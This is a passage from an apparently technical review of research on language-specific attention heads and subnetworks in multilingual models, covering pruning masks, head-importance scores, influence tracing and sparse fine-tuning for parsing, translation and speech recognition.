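| XNLI (entailment) | 74 | 102 | 74 (100%) | 52 (71%) |
| PAWS-X (paraphrase) | 102 | 88 | 77 (75%) | 62 (61%) |

The last column gives the calculated overlap expected if the two masks were unrelated. Random variation would typically change it by about three heads, so both observed overlaps are well above chance.

On XNLI, the English mask also contains all 88 heads that survived for Russian. The loop pruned 42 heads for English, and it pruned the same 42, plus others, for German and Russian. We would expect this if the loop removed heads in nearly the same order for all three languages but ran longer for German and Russian. The XNLI masks therefore provide no evidence of heads that matter for German or Russian but not for English.

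The PAWS-X masks differ more, with 25 heads surviving only for German and 11 only for English. Repeated runs in each language would show whether these differences come from the languages or from chance. A rough substitute is to compare them with Prasanna and colleagues' five BERT runs with different seeds, where Fleiss' kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32. The kappa between the German and English masks is about 0.59 on XNLI and 0.44 on PAWS-X. So the masks for two languages in XLM-R agreed more closely than the masks from different runs on one English task in BERT.

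The comparison is limited because Prasanna and colleagues also pruned feed-forward blocks and fine-tuned a new model for each run. Choenni and colleagues say in one place that they pruned a model fine-tuned in one language, but in another that they found the masks within the shared multilingual model. If all five masks came from one model, that alone would make them more alike. Still, changing the random seed can evidently produce differences at least as large as those between German and English.

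A language's mask also changes with the task, so XLM-R has no single German subnetwork. The pruning loop kept 102 heads for German paraphrases, 88 for German product reviews and 74 for German entailment, so at least 28 of the paraphrase heads are missing from the entailment mask. Many of the heads that all five languages share are in the lower layers for PAWS-X but in the higher layers for XNLI. Choenni and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that lower layers process more syntax and higher layers more meaning, since PAWS-X depends heavily on word order.

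### Do languages rank the heads differently?

A mask reduces each score to a choice between keeping and pruning a head, which can exaggerate small differences between heads. In *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared whole rankings of heads instead. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R in one language at a time, scored the heads by their absolute gradients on development data, and normalized the scores within each layer. Each task covered nine languages. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations between any two languages, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

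| Task | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.67 to 0.87 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 0.38 to 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Slot filling (picking out details from a request) | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.98 |

The lowest correlation, 0.38, is between Hebrew and Urdu, and it may be due more to differences between the datasets than between the languages. The Urdu dataset for names has about 290,000 training examples and the Hebrew one has under 3,000, and different teams built and labeled them. On part-of-speech tagging, where all the datasets use the same labels, the correlation is 0.70.

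A head with a large output tends to get a high gradient score on any text, which would make the rankings correlate even if languages used the heads differently. Ma and colleagues got more direct evidence by pruning. They ranked mBERT's heads using English data, pruned between 1 and 12 of them, fine-tuned the pruned model on English, and tested it on finding names in eight other languages. On average, the best F1 score in each language rose by 1.4 points when they pruned the lowest-ranked heads, but fell by 1.2 points when they pruned random heads and by 1.5 when they pruned the highest-ranked ones.

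Picking the best of up to 12 attempts inflates all three figures, but it can't explain the gap between them. Heads that matter little in English therefore seem to matter little in the other languages. The experiment is less informative about the most important heads, since removing them did hardly more damage than removing random ones. Fine-tuning after pruning probably let the remaining heads compensate.

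#### The same pattern in translation

Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, studied a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They first scored each head by its attention patterns, such as how strongly it concentrates on one token. By these measures, the same heads were important for all five languages.

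They also used a much slower method that measures translation quality directly. It switches off each head in turn, permanently removes the one whose absence lowers the BLEU score least, and repeats until no heads are left. For the 96 heads in the encoder, this takes 4,656 rounds of translation. About 30% of the heads could be removed with little loss in translation quality and no retraining. Pruning with a ranking made for one language did not work significantly better than pruning with a ranking made for all five.

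The slower method found a few exceptions. Switching off one encoder-decoder head raised the Korean score by 0.03 BLEU but lowered the other languages' scores by up to 0.5. One encoder head was very important for Korean and unimportant for Spanish. Korean was the only non-European language of the five, so a more varied set might have produced more exceptions. Every translation was also into English, which makes the decoder's task nearly the same each time and favors shared heads.

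In *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) pruned individual weights rather than heads and similarly found both language-neutral and language-specific subnetworks.

#### Sharing heads doesn't mean depending on them equally

Two languages can use the same heads but lose different amounts of accuracy when those heads are pruned. In *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021) pruned mBERT's heads at random, fine-tuned it on English entailment data, and tested it on XNLI. Pruning half the heads reduced accuracy across languages by about 5% of its original value, compared with about 2% on four English tasks.

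Budhraja and colleagues also removed whole layers of heads. Removing the bottom layers did the most harm to Turkish and Swahili and the least to languages with English-like word order. For the top layers, the order was reversed. They suggest that the bottom layers hold information that connects languages, while fine-tuning adapts the top layers to the English task. The languages in their sample that are most like English also tend to have the most pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grammar from the effect of data.

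### Do the masks favor training data in their own language?

Choenni and colleagues looked for specialization differently, by asking whether a language's subnetwork relies more on training examples in that language than the full model does. For each task, they fine-tuned XLM-R on 10,000 examples, 2,000 in each of five languages, and applied the subnetwork masks only at test time.

#### How TracIn traces a prediction

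To link predictions to training examples, they used TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. Training on an example $z$ moves the model's weights by $-\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To first order, this changes the loss on a test example by

$$-\eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the training step lowers the test loss. TracIn adds up these products over copies of the model saved after each epoch:

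$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_e) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_e)$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the weights after epoch $e$. A positive total means the training example helped the prediction, and a negative total means it interfered.

An example with a very large gradient can dominate this ranking, so Choenni and colleagues replaced the dot product with cosine similarity, which does not depend on the gradients' lengths. Suppose the test gradient is (1, 2), and two training examples have gradients of (2, 1) and (10, 0). The second example ranks higher by dot product (10 versus 4), but the first ranks higher by cosine similarity (0.80 versus 0.45).

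They computed these scores for 500 test examples in each language, using only examples that both the full model and the subnetwork classified correctly. For each test example, they took the 100 most helpful training examples and counted how many were in each language. If no language were favored, each would supply 20.

#### What the masks changed

Applying a language's mask usually increased that language's share of the most helpful examples by 1 to 8 percentage points, though English's share on XNLI did not change. Choenni and colleagues conclude that language-specialized subnetworks arise without special training.

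The specialization is mild, though. For German product reviews, 33% of the most helpful examples in the full model were in German, and the German mask raised this to 35%. The same mask raised the English share more, from 17% to 24%. The results for interfering examples were mixed, and some masks reduced interference from their own language's data.

The masks also seem to have reduced accuracy by more than the 95% threshold suggests. The masked multilingual model averaged 74.8% on the PAWS-X test set and 74.5% on the review test set, while the full model had reached 83% and 90% on the development sets. Differences between the datasets may account for some of the gap, but the influence scores probably describe a noticeably weaker model.

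#### Random masks and masks for other languages

Any mask could change the influence scores, because a switched-off head has a gradient of zero and its weights drop out of the calculation. Choenni and colleagues therefore shuffled the German PAWS-X mask with three random seeds. The real mask had raised German's share of the helpful examples by 2 points, but none of the shuffled masks raised it.

This supports their conclusion, but not strongly. If a shuffled mask were equally likely to raise or lower the German share, all three masks would fail to raise it one time in eight. They ran the test only in German, which they chose because its increase on PAWS-X was the smallest and so the easiest for a random mask to match.

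They also applied the English and Korean masks to German sentences. The English mask increased Korean's share of the interfering examples by 10 points and the Korean mask increased it by 8, while the shuffled masks tended to reduce it. So masks found by pruning behave differently from random ones. But the English mask had at least as large an effect as the Korean one, so heads that specialize in Korean can't fully explain the increase.

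### Language heads in text-generating models

Models that generate text offer a more direct test, because researchers can measure how well they predict ordinary text in each language. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, did this with three open models: Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They introduced a score called LAHIS, which adapts the gradient score so that it counts only the examples on which a head helps:

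$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\left|m_h \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

Here $m_h$ is the head's mask variable and $\mathcal{X}_c$ is a collection of text in language $c$. The last factor is 1 when the derivative is negative, meaning that weakening the head would raise the loss, and 0 otherwise. The three heads from the earlier discussion of absolute values show the difference:

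| Head | Derivatives on two inputs | Gradient score | LAHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30, −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| B | +0.05, +0.07 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C | −0.05, −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Unlike the gradient score, LAHIS separates head B, which harms the model on both inputs, from head C, which helps on both. But it ignores harm instead of subtracting it, so head A still gets the highest score even though it harms the model slightly more than it helps.

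#### Switching off each language's heads

Liu and colleagues scored the heads on Wikipedia articles in seven to ten languages per model. For each language, they switched off the top 2% of heads, excluding those that scored highly in every language. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 8 equally likely tokens.

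The table shows English and the language with the largest relative increase in each model:

| Model | Language | Intact model | Random heads off | Language's own heads off | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 17% |
| Aya-23-8B | Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 117% |
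| Mistral-7B | English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 | 77% |

Switching off random heads never raised perplexity by more than 5%. This comparison is a fairly weak test of specialization, since removing any important heads should do more damage than removing random ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how switching off one language's heads affected the others. For almost every language, switching off its own heads did more damage than switching off any other language's. This result parallels the double dissociations between tasks and is the strongest sign so far that some heads specialize in a language.

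English had the smallest relative increase in all three models. It may rely more on the general heads that Liu and colleagues left out, or its larger share of the training data may have given it more substitute heads.

#### How many heads do all languages share?

To find general heads, Liu and colleagues took each language's top 4% of heads in Aya and top 19% in Llama, and kept those that appeared in all ten languages' lists. These made up about 1% of all heads in Aya and 5% in Llama, or roughly a quarter of each language's top heads. If the lists had been chosen at random, almost no heads would appear in all ten.

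Switching off these general heads made the models' summaries of news articles much worse. Liu and colleagues scored each summary against a reference with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The average score fell from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while switching off random heads changed it by less than a point. (The paper's text gives a drop of 19.2 for Llama, but its table works out to 16.7.) In Aya, the score fell by 20 points for Indonesian but by less than 2 for Hindi.

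Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, found much more sharing of heads between languages. They studied retrieval heads, which help a model copy a fact from a long text. They hid a sentence in Wikipedia text and asked the model a question about it. A head scored a point whenever the model wrote a word from the hidden sentence while the head attended most to that word. They repeated this in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans.

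| Model | Retrieval heads | Found in all five languages | Found in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 203 of 784 | 58% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 of 1,024 | 46% | 12% |
| Phi-3.5 3B | 212 of 1,024 | 42% | 26% |

These percentages are shares of the heads found in any language. On average, between 63% and 73% of a single language's retrieval heads were common to all five languages. This is far more than the quarter in Liu and colleagues' models, but copying a word is much the same operation in any language, and a head is more likely to appear on all five lists than on all ten. The number of heads found in only one language is also uncertain. A head needed an average score of only 0.01 to qualify, so a tiny difference could put it above the threshold in one language and below it in another.

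Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, looked for shared heads in order to make models safer. They gave models short tasks in 12 languages, such as naming a country's capital, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted one head's average output from the unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They counted a head as universal if it ranked near the top in at least 9 of the 12 languages.

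*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) reports that editing the output weights of universal heads made Llama 3.1 8B give fewer harmful answers in all 12 languages. Across the five languages with the most training data, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 42% to 19%. Editing random heads also lowered the rate, to 32%, so part of the effect doesn't depend on which heads are edited.

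#### Steering a model with its language heads

If certain heads handle a language, changing their strength should change how the model treats text in that language. Liu and colleagues tested this with prompts containing two passages that disagreed about a person's job. One prompt described Alice as a scientist in Chinese, then as a teacher in Hindi, and asked in English which was right. The models tended to answer from the second passage. Strengthening the heads for the first passage's language, or switching off those for the second's, raised the share of answers based on the first passage by about 10 percentage points.

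The effect was larger when the problem was that the model wrote in the wrong language. Mistral-7B often summarized foreign articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Switching off between 1% and 5% of the heads, chosen for their importance to English, raised the share of summaries in the right language to 100% in all five languages tested. The summaries were at least as good as before. Each language had only 100 articles. The comparison was with the intact model, so it is unclear how much switching off random heads would have helped.

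Liu and colleagues also trained the strengths of each language's top heads while leaving all the model's other weights fixed. This meant adjusting only 14 to 20 numbers, using 200 examples, and took about 30 seconds. Accuracy on XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, rose in every model:

| Model | Intact | Random heads adjusted | Language's top heads adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.3% | 56.2% | 61.1% |
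| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

The choice of heads clearly matters here. But this time the top heads included the general ones, so the gains may have little to do with language-specific heads. Adjusting the heads chosen for a different language would help settle this.

### Why do studies find language heads in different layers?

The studies disagree most about where the language heads are. Liu and colleagues found them mostly in the lower layers. Banerjee and colleagues found the top heads of Llama 3.1 8B in layers 12 to 20 for languages with large or medium amounts of training data, and in layers 28 to 31 for Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, which have less. Banerjee's thesis repeats this result, so it isn't independent confirmation. In Qwen2.5 7B, Patel and colleagues found the strongest retrieval heads mainly in the final layers.

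These results may all be right, because each method looks for heads that do a different job. Predicting Wikipedia text depends on recognizing words and grammar, which lower layers could plausibly do. Banerjee and colleagues' method finds heads that carry information about which task to perform, and Patel and colleagues' finds heads that copy words into the output. Noise could also explain the late heads for Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. If a model does poorly at a task in some language, restoring a head's output will have little effect, so the ranking of heads will be noisier.

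In *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, Naufil (2026) switched off heads in the last dozen or so layers of Aya-23-8B, one at a time, and asked the model 500 questions in both English and Hindi. Naufil reports that some heads affect only English, some only Hindi, some both and some neither. But the paper lists only 12 of 384 heads as affecting neither language. In other models, most single heads have little effect, so the categories probably reflect changes in a few answers, which could easily be due to chance rather than specialization. The experiment also left out the lower layers, where Liu and colleagues found most of the important heads in the same model.

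Even when switching off a set of heads reduces accuracy much more in one language than in others, those heads may not be specific to that language. Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that connect a fact in one language to an answer in another, usually from English into the target language. These "retrieval-transition heads" were mostly in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, and their rankings were similar across target languages, with correlations typically between 0.61 and 0.95. Yet when the researchers switched off the top 25 for each language, accuracy on a test of reasoning and knowledge fell from 41% to 7% in German and from 33% to 4% in Afrikaans, but only from 43% to 31% in English and from 44% to 32% in Chinese. Qwen's training data includes a lot of English and Chinese, so the model may depend less on these heads in those two languages.

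## Does training inside a language's subnetwork help?

Applying a mask to a finished model can only remove heads. Sparse fine-tuning applies the masks during training, so that training on a language updates only that language's subnetwork. In parsing, translation and speech recognition, this usually improves the average result, although some languages do worse. The usual explanation is that it stops languages from interfering with each other, but that probably accounts for only part of the gain.

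### One training step

Each language first gets a mask from the pruning loop. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples in one language.
2. Run the forward pass with the heads outside that language's mask switched off, and compute the loss.
3. Run the backward pass and multiply the gradients by the mask, so that the weights of the switched-off heads have a gradient of zero.
4. Update the weights, then draw a batch in another language.

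The multiplication in step 3 is mostly a safeguard, because the weights of a switched-off head have a gradient of zero anyway. At test time, the model uses the mask for the language of the input.

All the languages still share one set of weights, and a head in two languages' masks is trained on both. Suppose Czech examples push one of a head's weights up by 0.3 and Arabic examples push it down by 0.2. If the head is in both masks, the weight rises by 0.1, which is too little for Czech and the wrong direction for Arabic. If the Arabic mask excludes the head, the weight rises by the full 0.3 and Arabic is unaffected. However, the model then can't use the head for Arabic, and Arabic examples don't train it.

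Head masks separate languages only slightly. The parsing masks described earlier switch off 13 to 37 of mBERT's 144 heads. Attention holds about a third of the weights in the layers, so training inside a language's subnetwork skips only about 3% to 9% of the layers' weights and still updates all the feed-forward blocks.

### Parsing 70 languages with seven masks

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks for Low-Resource Dependency Parsing*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) tested whether such masks help a parser learn new languages from very little data. This is the journal version of their 2022 preprint. It has 82 test sets in 70 languages, while the preprint had 86 in 74. Its averages are all about a point higher, but the gaps between methods are nearly the same.

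They first fine-tuned mBERT on about 12,500 English sentences without masks. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on Arabic, Czech, Estonian, Hindi, Italian, Norwegian and Russian. At each step, they averaged the losses from seven batches, one per language, each run under that language's mask. They replaced Korean with Estonian because they couldn't find a good subnetwork for Korean, so the results leave out a language on which the method had already failed.

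The model then trained on 20 labeled sentences for each test language. These languages had no masks of their own, so the model used the mask of the training language with the most similar grammar, according to a database of linguistic features. Using the mask of a randomly chosen training language instead gave lower scores on 78 of the 82 test sets, so the match matters.

The table shows the average labeled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the parser correctly identifies both the word they depend on and the type of link.

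| Training | No masks | Fixed masks | Masks updated during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.5 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
| Meta-learning | 40.7 | 40.3 | 40.9 |

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt quickly. It makes a copy of the model for each language, trains the copy on 20 sentences, and tests it on 20 others. It then adjusts the original weights so that future copies do better.

Fixed masks raised scores by 2.8 points with ordinary training but lowered them by 0.4 points with meta-learning. Masks and meta-learning may be solving much the same problem. The best model with masks beat the best one without them by only 0.6 points. Masks have a practical advantage, since ordinary training took about an hour and meta-learning about six, though finding the masks adds several hours.

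#### Gains and losses by language

The preprint by Choenni and colleagues lists every score. Under ordinary training, fixed masks raised 70 of the 86 scores and lowered 16. These are some of the largest changes in each direction:

| Language | Source of mask | No masks | Fixed masks | Updated masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligurian | Italian | 29.4 | 49.8 | 34.1 |
| Western Armenian | Czech | 43.0 | 57.0 | 49.1 |
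| Breton | Italian | 50.3 | 61.6 | 53.9 |
| Afrikaans | Norwegian | 65.9 | 63.6 | 65.9 |
| Tagalog (TRG dataset) | Arabic | 70.5 | 65.3 | 71.8 |
| Akkadian (PISANDUB dataset) | Italian | 17.3 | 11.4 | 18.4 |

Updated masks also lowered 16 scores, but mostly by less than a point.

Fixed masks worked best for languages that resembled a training language and had more text in mBERT's pretraining data. This is a drawback for a method meant for neglected languages, since 37 of the 70 test languages weren't in the pretraining data. Fixed masks also cut the parser's success on rare types of link from 12.5% to 6.4%.

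The size of the gain depends on the training languages. When Choenni and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven other languages, including Chinese, Finnish and Turkish, the average rose by 0.1 points without masks and fell by 1.1 with fixed masks. This reduced the advantage of fixed masks from 2.8 points to about 1.6.

#### How a mask can change during training

The best set of heads for a language may change as the model learns, but a fixed mask can't change with it. *Learning ASR pathways*, discussed below, used fixed masks for speech recognition. *Dynamic ASR Pathways* (2023) proposes adaptive masks because fixed masks make pruning decisions irreversible.

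In the parsing study, each head has an adjustable weight $w_h$ for each language. After every step, a threshold sets the mask $m_h$ to 0 for the 28 heads with the smallest weights and to 1 for the rest. The difficulty is that a tiny change in $w_h$ almost never changes $m_h$, so the derivative of the threshold is zero and gradient descent has nothing to work with. The straight-through estimator gets around this by using the threshold in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass:

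$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_h} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_h}$$

The right-hand side is the derivative used in the head-importance score, but here it keeps its sign. If it is negative, the head is helping, so its weight grows. Suppose a switched-off head has a weight of 0.020, the weakest active head has a weight of 0.021, and the derivative for the first head is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first head's weight rises to 0.025. If the other weight doesn't change, the first head is switched on and the other is switched off. The pruning loop, by contrast, never restores a head. However, the derivative gives a reliable estimate only for small changes, and switching a head on or off is a large change.

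Updated masks did worse than fixed ones in ordinary training, perhaps because the model adapts poorly to a set of heads that keeps changing. Mask size could also contribute, since the updated masks switch off 28 heads in every language, while the fixed masks for Arabic and Czech switch off only 13. But size is a less likely explanation, because the fixed Norwegian mask switches off 24 heads and still raised the score from 73.2 to 79.8, while the updated mask reached only 73.6.

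With meta-learning, updated masks had the highest average score, but this result depends on one language, Yupik. In the preprint, they raised the Yupik score from 8.8 to 33.9, largely because the parser learned a label for inflectional suffixes. That gain alone adds 0.29 points to the average over 86 test sets, which is more than the entire 0.25-point advantage over meta-learning without masks.

#### Better heads or less interference?

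A mask could help a language in two ways. It could switch off heads that are bad for that language, or it could stop other languages from changing the heads it uses. Choenni and colleagues separated the two by masking only one language, then by masking only the other six. Averaged over the seven training languages, the scores work out as follows:

| Masks during training | Average score |
|---|---|
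| None | 74.5 |
| Only on the language tested | 77.6 |
| Only on the other six | 77.8 |
| On all seven | 78.5 |

Either kind of masking alone gives at least three-quarters of the full gain. Reduced interference is a plausible cause, since the other languages' masks help even when the tested language uses every head.

The Norwegian results make this less certain. Norwegian's score rose by about 7 points with masking for only Norwegian, only Czech, only Arabic, or the six languages other than Norwegian. Choenni and colleagues conclude that Norwegian suffers more from interference. But because four such different changes had the same effect, the Norwegian score without masks may instead have been unusually low in that run. Repeating the unmasked training with several seeds would show which explanation is right.

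They also measured interference directly, by counting how often the gradients of two languages conflicted (had a negative cosine similarity). Fixed masks reduced conflicts from 42% of cases to 26%, and updated masks reduced them to 38%, which matches the order of the scores. However, the average similarity was between 0.03 and 0.07 in all three models, so many similarities were probably close to zero, where a small change can flip the sign. Meta-learning without masks also scored higher than ordinary training, even though it had more conflicts (55%). Conflicts therefore explain the differences in scores only partly, at best.

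The choice of heads mattered as well. On the training languages, shuffled masks of the same size scored about 5 points lower than the real ones and slightly lower than using no masks. Masks on individual weights, chosen by magnitude, did worse than head masks on 76% of the test languages.

### Does the gain come from separating the languages?

If sparse fine-tuning works by keeping languages apart, each subnetwork should rely more on training examples in its own language. Choenni and colleagues tested this on XLM-R in their 2023 study of modularity. They used TracIn and the masks described earlier, this time applying the masks during training as well as at test time.

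| Language | PAWS-X: masks at test time only | PAWS-X: masks in training too | Reviews: masks at test time only | Reviews: masks in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.0% | 78.8% | 75.3% | 76.4% |
| English | 78.6% | 83.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Spanish | 78.2% | 80.5% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| French | 82.1% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Korean | 67.1% | 69.9% | – | – |
| Chinese | – | – | 69.5% | 71.1% |
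| Average | 74.8% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 75.7% |

German accounts for 60% of the total gain on PAWS-X, and French lost accuracy.

Both columns for each task show masked models, so this comparison differs from the one in the parsing study. A model trained with all its heads loses accuracy when some are masked at test time, and training with the masks lets it adapt. Much of the gain may just be recovery of that lost accuracy. The unmasked model's development-set scores, given earlier, were higher than these averages, so there is no sign that sparse fine-tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning here.

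The subnetworks didn't consistently specialize. They relied less on a language's own examples than the fully fine-tuned model did for Korean on PAWS-X and for Chinese, French and Spanish on the reviews. Reliance rose most for French on PAWS-X, by 6 percentage points, and French was the only language to lose accuracy. Across all languages and stages of training, more specialized subnetworks were less accurate.

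Choenni and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from languages sharing what they learn, not from each subnetwork's specialization. The negative correlation between specialization and accuracy is weak support for this on its own, because it includes models saved early in training. Models tended to rely on same-language examples first and draw on other languages later. Accuracy normally rises during training, so it would be negatively correlated with specialization even if specialization did no harm. Comparing only fully trained models would avoid this problem but leave just ten data points.

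They also trained with shuffled masks on PAWS-X. The English subnetwork then relied on English for 97% of its most helpful examples, far more than any real subnetwork did, but accuracy averaged only about 56% across languages, where chance is 50%. So any set of heads can become specialized, and specialization is not enough for good performance. The experiment doesn't show that specialization caused the poor performance, since a model that has barely learned the task may not have learned enough to benefit from other languages.

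Languages with more similar masks helped each other more, and mask overlap was not strongly related to how much the languages interfered with each other. If that holds more widely, it should be possible to increase sharing without increasing interference. But the overlap may not be what causes the benefit, because similar languages may have similar masks and also help each other for reasons unrelated to the masks.

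Together, the two studies don't support the idea that each language does better simply by having its own part of the model. The parsing results make it plausible that subnetworks give languages some protection from interference, but the masks leave most heads shared, and that sharing may be just as important.

### Translation and speech

Studies of translation and speech have better controls, although most of them mask individual weights or small blocks of weights instead of heads.

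Lu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Language Adaptive Cross-lingual Speech Representation Learning with Sparse Sharing Sub-networks*, pretrained a speech model on unlabeled audio in ten languages. To find the masks, they trained the model further on each language and removed the 40% of weights closest to zero. They then continued the multilingual training with the masks and measured how often the model misidentified speech sounds:

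| Masks | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| None, with the same amount of extra training | 14.1% |
| One mask shared by all ten languages | 14.5% |
| Ten random masks | 16.0% |
| Ten masks, one found for each language | 13.0% |

These results are the clearest evidence that masks need to be language-specific. Extra training explains little of the gain, pruning with a single mask explains none of it, and separating the languages at random makes performance worse. Spanish, French and Italian, the three tested languages with the most audio, improved most, as expected if they had been losing capacity to the other languages.

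When Lu and colleagues pruned each layer separately, masks based on gradients had an error rate of 13.8%, compared with 12.9% for masks based on weight size. This isn't necessarily evidence against the head-importance score, because they averaged the gradient over the data before squaring it, which lets positive and negative values cancel. The size-based masks also benefited from 50,000 additional training steps in each language.

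In *Learning ASR pathways*, Yang, Tjandra and colleagues (2022) pruned 70.6% of the weights in the main layers of a speech recognizer for four languages. The average word error rate was 15.6% for the full model, 18.8% with one shared mask and 14.8% with a mask for each language. Four masks together use more weights than one, so the team also tried a larger shared mask for a fairer comparison. Its error rate works out to 19.8%, oddly worse than the smaller mask's, which suggests that the shared-mask results are unstable. Separate pruned models, each trained on one language, averaged 15.1%. English did better in its own model than in the shared model with language-specific masks, so the masks evidently don't remove all the interference, but the three languages with less data did better in the shared model.

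Lin, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave each translation direction its own mask in *Learning Language Specific Sub-network for Multilingual Machine Translation*. On 18 languages paired with English, the average BLEU score rose by 1.2 in a smaller model and 0.6 in a larger one, while random masks lowered it by 2.4 and 1.6 respectively. In the smaller model, the gain was 1.7 for the languages with the most data and 0.7 for those with the least. The larger model's smaller gain is consistent with languages competing for limited capacity.

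Their largest gains probably have a different cause, because there the masks seem to work largely as a signal for which language to write. For pairs the model had never trained on, such as French to Spanish, they combined the encoder mask for French to English with the decoder mask for English to Spanish. This raised the French-to-Spanish score from 6.4 to 23.0 BLEU, and the average gain over 30 such pairs was 8.3. Without masks, the model usually wrote in the wrong language. Only 15% of its French-to-Spanish translations were in Spanish, compared with 78% with the masks. In a test on French to Chinese, replacing the encoder mask with another language's did little harm, but replacing the decoder mask ruined the translations.

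### Larger models

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They froze the attention heads and trained only selected neurons in the feed-forward blocks, using up to 100 million tokens of text in one language. The forward pass still used the whole model.

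To find a language's neurons, they measured how often each neuron was active in each of 12 languages. For each neuron, they divided the 12 rates by their total and computed the entropy of the resulting shares, the measure described earlier for attention weights. Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly in a few languages. They kept low-entropy neurons that were also active often enough in the target language. These made up between 0.2% and 1% of the model's parameters.

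The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column mixes translation scores and accuracies in the 12 languages, and the second covers general tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Parameters trained | Target languages | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| The language's neurons | 33.0 | 63.0 |
| The same number of random neurons | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| LoRA (small added matrices) | 28.4 | 56.1 |
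| The whole model | 11.9 | 25.5 |

Training the whole model did so badly that the training settings were probably poor, so training random neurons is the more useful comparison. On the translation tests, it scored within a point of training the language's own neurons. Most of the difference between the two comes from reading comprehension and topic classification, where training random neurons made the model worse than the original. Reading comprehension accuracy was 66.5% in the original model, 66.8% after training the language's neurons and 59.8% after training random ones. Choosing the right neurons therefore seems to help mainly by preventing the model from losing other skills.

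The random neurons are an imperfect control because they were spread evenly across the layers, while most of the language neurons were in the upper layers. Training random neurons in the same layers as the language neurons might have done less damage. The gains varied by model and language. Aya Expanse 8B improved in all 12 languages, including by 21.5 points in Maltese, but Llama got slightly worse in Georgian, and Mistral Nemo 12B got worse in Latvian, Nepali and Slovenian.

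Gurgurov and colleagues mention an earlier attempt that chose neurons in the same way but trained LoRA matrices on top of them, with only limited gains in three languages with plenty of data. Their own experiments trained each language separately, so updates for one language could not conflict with updates for another. The results are therefore evidence that sparse training can limit forgetting, but they don't show that head masks would reduce interference between languages in a model of this size.
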